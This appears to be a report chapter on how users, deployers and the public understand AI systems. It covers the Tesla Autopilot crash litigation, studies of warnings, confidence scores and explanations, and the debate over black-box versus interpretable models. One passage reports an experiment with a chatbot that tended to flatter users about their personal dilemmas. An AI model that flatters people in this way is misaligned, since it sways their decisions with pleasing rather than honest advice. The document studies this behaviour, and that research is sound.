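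Users also need to know what to tell a system, as a study of medical advice shows. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

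| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out symptoms the model needed, and some did not follow its correct suggestions. All three models date from 2024, and newer products such as Copilot Health may reduce these problems by asking follow-up questions. The older models had already done well on the same scenarios without users, so only a trial with members of the public could show how much those questions help.

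### The Autopilot case

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida. The car's Autopilot could steer within a lane and control its speed, but it needed the driver to watch the road. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator to go 62. He dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

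McGee's beliefs about Autopilot became central to the lawsuit against Tesla. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee knew the driver had to stay in control at all times and the car would not stop at signs and lights. But McGee also thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes, and expected it to stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom compared this to a ship's captain who accepts responsibility for the voyage but believes the first mate can safely take over.

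McGee was right about who was responsible but wrong about what the car could do. A message that only repeats who is responsible does not correct that mistake. The car displayed messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but not what could happen if they didn't. Bloom considered these messages closer to instructions than warnings. The owner's manual, available on the car's touchscreen, did warn of injury and death, but McGee had not read it.

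Experience had not corrected the belief either. In three months of ownership, McGee received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car withdrew Autopilot because the driver was not paying attention. McGee often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Each safe trip may have made inattention seem harmless. But by the rule of three, a driver who has looked away 300 times without a crash can conclude only that the chance of a crash per glance is probably below 1%.

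The evidence that Tesla had encouraged false beliefs was mixed. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. The same share of a fleet of 100,000 cars would be about 7,000 drivers. But the plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused users. McGee denied that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had influenced the purchase, though McGee had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one of people driving without their hands.

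At the trial, McGee said, "I trusted the technology too much" (The Week, *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question*, 2025). In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The award against the company was $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Insurance Journal, 2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the danger of distracted driving is obvious and that manufacturers need not warn of obvious risks. It adds that ordinary consumers in 2019 knew they had to supervise such systems and would not have expected the car to take over again while they were pressing the accelerator. The pretrial record gives this argument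 some support. Just over a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake. But the argument is mainly about McGee's duty to watch the road, while Bloom considered whether McGee understood how little the car would do if nobody was watching the road.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the case, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

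In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" in marketing was misleading, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla has changed its branding, agreeing to drop the name to avoid a 30-day ban on sales in the state. It also settled at least four other lawsuits over Autopilot crashes after losing the Benavides trial.

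The verdict does not prove that a false belief caused a third of the crash. The plaintiffs also argued that the car lacked useful safety features, and their experts conceded that a phone could have distracted McGee even without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars.

The plaintiffs named three features that could have helped prevent the crash even if the driver misunderstood Autopilot: blocking Autopilot on unsuitable roads, watching the driver with a camera, and braking automatically for hazards outside the lane. According to the manual, the steering feature was for limited-access highways, but McGee was still able to use it on a two-lane county road. These features have drawbacks. The Chamber warns that a car that brakes for more hazards will also brake for imaginary ones and risk being hit from behind, and the plaintiffs' experts admitted that blocking Autopilot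 would not have stopped McGee from accelerating. But a maker that leaves these features out depends more on every driver knowing what the system can't do.

### Understanding beyond the user

People who never operate a system make many of the important decisions about it. The deployer decides what the system is for, so a manager's false belief about it can affect every case. If a clerk wrongly believes that the airline's software can read handwriting, the mistake affects that clerk's files, but if the head of claims believes it, the airline may remove the human check on all handwritten certificates.

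Parasuraman and Riley called this kind of decision "abuse", meaning that designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who have to work with the result. Relying on test scores can lead to such decisions. For example, a health service that knew only how well Bean and colleagues' models performed alone would greatly overestimate how often patients who used them identified a relevant condition. To choose well, the service would also need to know how ordinary people perform with the system.

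People affected by a decision need to understand it well enough to contest it. Suppose the software reads "17 March" on a death certificate as "11 March" and the airline rejects the claim. If the airline tells the customer only that the claim failed, the customer may assume that the fare rules exclude it. If the airline explains that software read the date on the certificate as 11 March, the customer can see the mistake at once and reply with a photograph.

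Those replies also help the airline. If the software wrongly rejects 190 claims and only one customer in ten complains, an airline that monitors the software through complaints learns of only 19 of those errors. The customers least likely to complain may be those who understand least about what happened, so the airline could also misjudge whom its errors affect.

The public also has a stake, since these systems can affect people like Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had neither bought a Tesla nor agreed to its warnings. Voters and their representatives help decide whether such systems may use public roads, and under what conditions, and they can't decide sensibly if they have false beliefs about the risks.

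Users get some of their information from the companies that sell the products. Musk claimed that Autopilot would have saved about half a million people if every car had it. Tesla also published figures on its website purportedly showing that cars using Autopilot were far safer than cars without it. Readers need to know where people drove to interpret such figures. A feature meant for highways, which have few junctions and pedestrians, should have a lower crash rate per mile than ordinary driving even if it adds nothing to safety.

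Misunderstanding can also lead people to reject useful systems, as the paper-mill operators did. Waymo's driverless cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast, relied on the driver to notice what it missed. Someone who thinks of both as "self-driving cars" might oppose Waymo's service because of the Autopilot crash in Key Largo, or look away from the road in a Tesla because a Waymo car drove well without anyone at the wheel.

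## What helps people understand how a system behaves

Organisations can correct false beliefs about an AI system with documents, warnings, confidence scores, explanations or training. Researchers have tested most of these aids, and several changed people's opinions of a system's answers more than their decisions.

Suppose an airline wants its claims staff to know where its certificate-reading software goes wrong. It has these options.

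| Aid | What a clerk could learn from it | When the clerk would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Which scans the software can't handle | On the first day, if at all |
| Model or system card | Test results and unsupported uses | Rarely |
| Warning on the screen | The software makes mistakes | With every claim |
| Displayed confidence | This reading is 62% likely to be right | With every claim |
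| Explanation | The software took the date from this line | With every claim |
| Prompt to think first | What the clerk makes of the certificate alone | With every claim |
| Practice with feedback | Handwritten sevens often come out as ones | During training |
| AI literacy course | AI can be wrong without any sign of doubt | During training |

### Feeling informed, knowing and relying

People can feel well informed about a system, answer questions about it correctly, or rely on it appropriately, and any of these can happen without the others. A clerk may find the software's screen helpful without knowing that the software misreads handwriting. McGee, the driver in the Autopilot crash, would have correctly said that he had to stay in control of the car, but he still reached down for a phone.

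Ratings of helpfulness measure only how people feel, and quizzes measure what they know. To measure reliance, researchers mix right and wrong outputs and count how many of each people accept. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise chatbots' answers, similarly distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. People can gain knowledge without making better decisions. When Steyvers and colleagues matched a model's wording to its internal confidence, people got better at judging its answers, but their own answers did not improve.

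### Documents and warnings

Instructions for use explain how to operate a system, and the EU's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. Developers describe a model's purpose, test results and limitations in a model card, and do the same for a whole product in a system card. These documents can include details that don't fit in a warning, such as separate error rates for handwritten certificates.

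Users benefit from cards only if they open them. McGee, for example, had not read Tesla's manual. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) put links to sources beside half of a chatbot's answers, and 189 of their 308 participants never opened one, though it took only a single click. Cards are therefore better suited to the people who choose a system. If the head of claims learns from a card that the software wrongly rejects 7% of valid certificates with more handwriting, the airline can keep having staff check such certificates, and the clerks don't need to read the card.

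A warning on the screen usually states only that the system can be wrong, but there is evidence that it helps. Some of the best comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which compared a permanent disclaimer with two subtler aids. One highlighted the words a language model was uncertain about, and the other gave advice that implied an answer without stating it. On logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance. People who saw it were less likely to follow bad advice or reject good advice. When people estimated numbers from images, none of the aids clearly improved appropriate reliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which discusses this 400-participant experiment, adds that people in some groups became more confident after relying on the model badly.

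Experiments are short, but a clerk who checks 50 certificates a day would see the same warning about 11,000 times a year. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing a repeated warning, or may take it as a sign of openness and trust the system more. In an interview for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), one chatbot user similarly read a low-confidence label as the company's way of showing that "we're trying".

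Warnings can also change people's opinion of a system without changing their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, and the rest saw a banner above the chat throughout. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI did not measurably change people's opinion of it. Banners that disclosed the flattery made people think the chatbot was less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. Asking users only for their opinion of the chatbot would therefore have made these banners seem more effective than they were.

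### Confidence scores and cautious wording

A confidence score applies to a single answer, unlike a general warning, so it could help people decide which answers to check. Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked for Meta at the time, tested such displays on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong dose started at five times the right one. Depending on the group, the screenshot also showed high or low confidence, source icons, both, or neither.

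On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and of wrong answers at 3.63, so they could hardly tell them apart. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The indicator therefore affected their judgment about as much as whether the answer was right. But the researchers showed both high and low confidence with both right and wrong answers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether accurate indicators would help people. The results do show that any indicator is likely to have only a small effect on a first impression.

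People also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer matched its source. Several people switched between meanings during the conversation. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, which would give a user little reason to check it again.

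Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, studied how people use information about a model's uncertainty. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from the model GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading over the most uncertain words.

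None of the displays made people more accurate. People without a display got 66% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 62% and 65%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Shading the uncertain words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. When people saw scores for each step, they opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, possibly because they felt they could judge the answer from the scores alone. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that accuracy did not improve partly because models' scores are often too confident. They did not select questions with good scores, since real users wouldn't have that advantage.

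Even a well-calibrated confidence score only partly separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 questions, it would answer fewer than 40. A user who acted only on answers with high scores would face the same trade-off.

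Developers can also have a model express doubt in words, and people respond strongly to this wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when different phrases came before it.

| Phrase before the answer | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
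| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

"Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" mean almost the same in ordinary speech, so developers can't safely choose such phrases by intuition. Villavicencio and colleagues cite another experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. Cautious wording is useful only if it varies with the model's real chance of being wrong. If a chatbot hedged every answer, people would either ignore the hedging or rely less on its right answers too.

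### Explanations of single answers

In early studies, people did better when an AI explained its advice. This seemed to confirm many researchers' hope that explanations would help people catch errors, because a bad explanation would expose a bad answer. But the AI was usually much more accurate than the people, so an explanation could improve their results merely by persuading them to defer to the AI.

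In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used AI systems that were about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer LSAT questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlights of the words that most influenced the AI's answer did no better, at 88%. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Explanations written by a human expert were not significantly better.

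Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that such results occur because people often skip checking an explanation when checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. To test this, they ran five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

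In the main study, with 340 people, the path did not affect over-reliance when the mazes were small or medium. It reduced over-reliance when the mazes were the largest size, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because solving the maze was hard but following the path was easy. Further studies found less over-reliance when explanations were easier to check or when a right answer earned people more money.

The airline can use the same reasoning to design its screen. Checking an output is worthwhile if q × L > k, where q is the chance that the output is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and k is the cost of checking. Suppose the software misreads one date in 50 and each mistake costs $100. A check that always finds the mistake is worth up to $2, or four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. If the clerk needs six minutes to find the date in a long scan, skipping the check is reasonable.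 Showing the relevant line beside the software's reading cuts the check to a few seconds, which makes it worthwhile.

Errors in explanations are unusually easy to spot in mazes, because anyone can see a path cross a wall. They are harder to see in a language model's explanation. Kim and colleagues asked participants eight yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong. Participants had help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which answered half the questions correctly. Theta's explanations came from a 2024 version of ChatGPT, and its sources from the search engine Perplexity.

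| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Overall accuracy (the average of the right and wrong cases) still stayed close to chance. Accuracy should be higher in everyday use, because the questions were deliberately hard and Theta was often wrong.

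Explanations had a much larger effect on how well informed people felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the justification for Theta's wrong answers at 2.8 without an explanation or sources and 5.5 with an explanation. They also rated the justification for right answers at 5.5 when there was an explanation.

Some explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One from Theta included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures that put the share at about half (213 million of 430 million). Participants still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those that had consistent ones.

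When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but did not open them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more often. The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they do little to support an answer.

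*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations affected neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they reported relying on the AI. Average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 without an explanation, and 5.78 and 5.70 with two kinds of explanation. This is consistent with the increase in agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because people may not notice that an explanation has influenced them.

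### Thinking first and practising

Designers can also make people think before they see the AI's advice, for example by making them wait or give their own answer first. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such prompts reduced agreement with both wrong and right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might reject the most effective one. The extra effort is easier to justify for a few serious decisions than for 50 certificates a day.

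Practice with feedback lets people see a system's errors for themselves. Workers in the assembly-line game learned Marvin's weak spots this way, but all of them received feedback, so the game did not show how much the feedback helped.

Feedback affects trust. Warren and colleagues eventually told participants whether the answer in the screenshot was right. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, average trust rose by 0.5 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.4 after a wrong one. By then, it no longer mattered which indicator they had seen. But one error teaches people little about where a system fails, and a clerk who sees one misread certificate may start to distrust the software on printed ones too.

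Training cases therefore need to include enough errors of each important kind. If the airline's software is wrong on 2% of certificates and a clerk practises on 50 random ones, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that the clerk sees no errors. The airline should add known errors to the practice set and tell the clerk how common they are in ordinary work. Without that figure, the clerk may learn to recognise the errors but greatly overestimate how often they occur.

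### What the public knows

AI literacy courses teach people about AI in general, which may not tell them when to doubt a particular answer. Villavicencio and colleagues recruited only people who had a degree, some familiarity with data analysis and experience using language models. When shown no display of uncertainty, these participants rejected only about half of the model's wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, no better than chance, even though they could search the web. General familiarity with AI was clearly not enough, although the medical questions were hard and the result doesn't mean that courses are useless.

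In May 2025, Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 81% remembered receiving a false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, so most users know that chatbots make mistakes. About 79% were at least moderately confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate. But in the experiment a month later, people from the same polling panel rated right and wrong answers almost equally.

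Only 14 of the 1,000 respondents reported that they always checked a chatbot's answers, and 39 that they never did. People mostly checked by searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot provided. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common methods, although 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice. The interviews revealed some mistaken ideas about how chatbots work. One person saw links as a sign that the chatbot had done research to reach its answer, even though the same person had found that chatbots can invent links.

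In *Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with less objective knowledge about AI were usually more inclined to use it, the opposite of what most people expect. Their evidence comes from data from several countries and six further studies. They attribute the pattern to a sense of magic and awe, which people who know less about AI are more likely to feel when it does something that seems to require human qualities.

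People who are receptive to AI don't necessarily rely on it too much, and someone who knows little about AI can still use a good tool sensibly. But the finding matters for anyone planning a course, because a voluntary course that attracts people who already know a lot about AI could miss many of AI's keenest users.

### Who carries the burden

Informing users can shift work and blame from the maker to the public, as Air Canada tried to do with Moffatt. People ask Microsoft's products 50 million health questions a day, and spending 30 seconds checking each answer would take them more than 400,000 hours. When a company fixes a common error, users no longer have to check for it.

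Companies also have mixed motives for informing people. Tully and colleagues suggest that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, and that an aura of magic could help companies attract users. A company that followed this advice would attract customers partly because they don't understand its product, then rely on them to notice the product's mistakes. People who never use the system, such as pedestrians in front of a self-driving car, can't protect themselves by reading its manual.

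The usual reply is that information supplements safe design and does not replace it. No design removes every error, and the user may be the only one who knows that a certificate is smudged or that a symptom started after a long flight. If a company hid the remaining errors, users would still encounter them but be less prepared to catch them.

This reply is correct but incomplete. Many people don't open links, and most of the aids in the experiments changed decisions only slightly or only for some tasks, which limits what companies can claim for a notice. A company should therefore consider what would happen if nobody read the notice. If the airline would make a small overpayment that it could recover, a notice may be enough. If a bereaved customer could lose a valid claim, the airline also needs its software to enforce the rule that only staff may reject a claim.

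### A sample notice

A notice for the airline's claims staff should describe specific errors and a quick way to find them. It should appear next to the certificate and the software's reading, where staff will see it before they decide. To test it, the airline could show the notice to half of the staff, give everyone the same batch of certificates, including some the software misread, and compare how many errors each half catches and how many correct readings each half rejects. With the invented figures for this software, the notice might look like this.

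| Certificate reader | Notice for claims staff |
|---|---|
| Task | Compares the name and date on a death certificate with the claim. Does not check how the customer was related to the person who died. |
| Range | Scans of 200 to 600 dots per inch, tilted by up to 10 degrees, with up to a quarter of the entries handwritten. |
| Known errors | Wrongly rejects 1 in 100 valid certificates if up to a tenth of the entries are handwritten, and 7 in 100 if more are. Sometimes reads a handwritten 7 as a 1. May accept up to 4 in 100 claims that the certificate does not support. |
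| If you are unsure | Compare the name and date with the picture beside them. If you can't read them, ask the customer for a new scan. Never reject a claim before reading the certificate yourself. |

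## Whether a system can be safe without being explainable

Claims staff can learn from the sample notice where the certificate reader goes wrong, but not how it turns an image into a name and a date. If the reader is a large neural network, the airline's engineers may not know either. People disagree about whether such a system, often called a black box, can be safe enough for serious decisions. Some think good evidence of performance is enough, while others think people can't foresee when a system will fail if they don't know how it reaches its outputs.

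### The case for relying on performance

Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies patients' moods. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible when treating breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. If results matter more than theories, choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it may harm patients. If a black-box model finds 95 of every 100 cancers and a simpler model finds 90, a hospital that chooses the simpler one will miss five more cancers in every 100.

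*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends a philosophical version of this view called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checks against known answers and real data, tests of whether results are artefacts of the model, the algorithm's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

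They also doubt that an added explanation solves the problem. Suppose a second program reports that a skin-cancer model relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor has to trust that the second program, which may be just as opaque, describes the first correctly. This is a good objection to explanations added to a black box, but it hardly applies to a model simple enough to read in full.

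Durán and Jongsma don't think an algorithm's reliability settles what a doctor should do. An algorithm might correctly identify a premature baby as having a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor would give antibiotics at once, while another would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the result, and they couldn't settle which risk to accept by learning more about the algorithm.

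The Ministry of Defence takes a similar position in paragraph 60 of its 2024 directive. It accepts that explaining how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision can be difficult or impossible. "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", it says, so testing is critical. Staff can still judge the overall risk and decide whether the benefits justify it. The following paragraphs require teams to work out how much each group, from designers to civilians, needs to understand. If teams have good reason to withhold full details, they should find another way to give people enough understanding.

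### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for interpretable models, whose form is restricted so that people can follow them. One such model predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years, using three rules about age, sex and past offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions.

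COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With only three pieces of information, about 3% of forms would contain a mistake, and the defendant could easily check them all. Rudin notes that COMPAS may not be complicated. Its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it, so it is opaque because the company keeps it secret for commercial reasons.

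Rudin mainly objects that explanations added to a model can't match it everywhere, since an explanation that did could replace the model. They may also reproduce its predictions using factors the model doesn't use. If a model uses age and criminal history, and both are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could predict the model's outputs well. A defendant given that explanation would wrongly believe that the model had used race to decide the case.

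The two sides also disagree about how much less accurate interpretable models are. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth, at least for data in which each variable has a clear meaning. While predicting failures in New York's power grid, Rudin's team found that different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more by reading the models, which exposed errors in the data that they could correct.

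Rudin (2025) offers a reason for this in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. When outcomes are noisy, so that people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes, many different models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. But Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language, where the right answer usually follows from the input, as when a model identifies a chair in a picture. The airline's certificate reader and every chatbot belong to these fields. *Transparent AI* (2025) also accepts that the performance gap may be larger for subtle patterns in complex data, but argues that some loss of performance may be justified in medicine, lending and criminal justice.

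Recent measurements offer some support for both sides. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box scored 0.917 for discrimination and an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input scored 0.900, so the black box ranked about 17 more pairs of cases correctly in every 1,000. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of donated kidneys, found that interpretable rules lost almost no accuracy on the cases they decided with the most certainty, and that most of the extra errors came from less certain cases. A hospital could therefore use interpretable rules for the clear cases and pass the rest to a more complex model or a doctor.

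Rudin proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least let buyers see how much accuracy they gain by accepting an opaque model.

### A classifier that recognised the hospital

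A study of an X-ray classifier shows what each side's methods can detect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. They then tested the networks on new images, including some from a third hospital system in Indiana. The discrimination scores from these tests compare pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without.

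| Test images | Discrimination score |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The combined score is higher than the score for either hospital because the network could raise it by recognising which hospital an image came from. In nearly three quarters of the combined pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, regardless of what their images showed, scored 0.861.

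A separate network identified the hospital correctly in more than 99.9% of images from these two sites. One clue was a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because in a sample of 100 NIH images, nearly three quarters of an image's regions, on average, were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

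To test whether the networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues made new training sets with equal numbers of patients from each hospital. When 5% of patients at both hospitals had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at those hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana images included 39 cases of pneumonia, so part of the drop there may be chance, but the large gain at the original hospitals did not carry over to Indiana.

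#### Checks that need no access

Models that used the shortcut scored well on the ordinary test, which used new images from the same two hospitals. Scoring each hospital separately revealed the shortcut, as did testing on images from elsewhere. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used this second method, training models on one British dataset and testing them on images from an independent hospital in Leeds and another in Spain.

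Testers can also change the images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to estimate age from X-rays of hands after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. To measure a model's dependence on the tag, they added it to images the model had placed in other age groups and counted how many the model then moved into the youngest group. They treated a model as dependent on the tag if more than 85% of these images moved, and as normal if less than 10% did.

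*RoentMod* (2025) uses AI to edit real chest X-rays, so researchers can change one feature and see how a classifier's diagnosis changes. A tester could also cover the lungs. If the classifier still detected pneumonia well, it would have to be using something other than the lungs.

None of these checks requires access to the model's workings, but most require someone to suspect a particular shortcut. Even testing at a new hospital won't reveal a shortcut that works everywhere. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier that detected tubes might score well at every hospital and still miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testers who thought of this could measure performance separately on patients without tubes.

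#### Checks that need access

Zech and colleagues noticed the problem with a black box, although Rudin wrote that it "would never have gone unnoticed" if they had used an interpretable model, or even a black box with explanations. They did use heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, to find the metal token, but they were already looking for signs of which hospital an image came from.

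Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who don't already suspect that a model relies on a tag in its images. They compared heat maps with two other methods, one that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names and one that lists influential training images. When the researchers knew about the tag and examined tagged images, heat maps usually highlighted it. But heat maps also tended to highlight it for normal models that ignored it, so an engineer could reject a sound model. On images without the tag, none of the methods reliably revealed a model's reliance on it.

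The researchers then showed 200 people a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely". Half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. When the classifier relied on a false signal and participants had received no warning, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, so explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who had received a warning, only those using the concept method rejected the model, with a median rating of 2.

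*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) found that explanations contain considerable information about unknown shortcuts. This is compatible with the results of the experiment with hands, where most heat maps from normal and tag-dependent models looked rather different even on untagged images, but an engineer with only one model would have nothing to compare it with. Better software might detect differences that people miss.

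Inspecting how a model works is most valuable when it suggests a problem that nobody had thought to test for. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have discharged the people who most needed treatment. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma on the prediction. Defenders of black boxes correctly reply that the original prediction was right for patients receiving normal care, and that the danger lay in using it for a different decision. But reading the model helped to reveal that danger before anyone used it that way.

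### Looking inside large models

The network that Zech and colleagues used had almost seven million adjustable numbers, and current language models have thousands of times as many. Nobody can read that many numbers the way they can read three rules about past offences. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify which internal components produce a particular behaviour.

Interpretability researchers developed many of their methods on language models. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies them to a chest X-ray classifier that may use a hospital code in the corner of the image as a shortcut. The study examines which attention heads, the components that control which parts of an input influence one another, carry out the shortcut, and whether removing them helps or just makes the model worse. This matters for clinics with few resources, which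 may receive a model trained at a large hospital that stamps its code on every image, while their own scanners stamp a different code or none.

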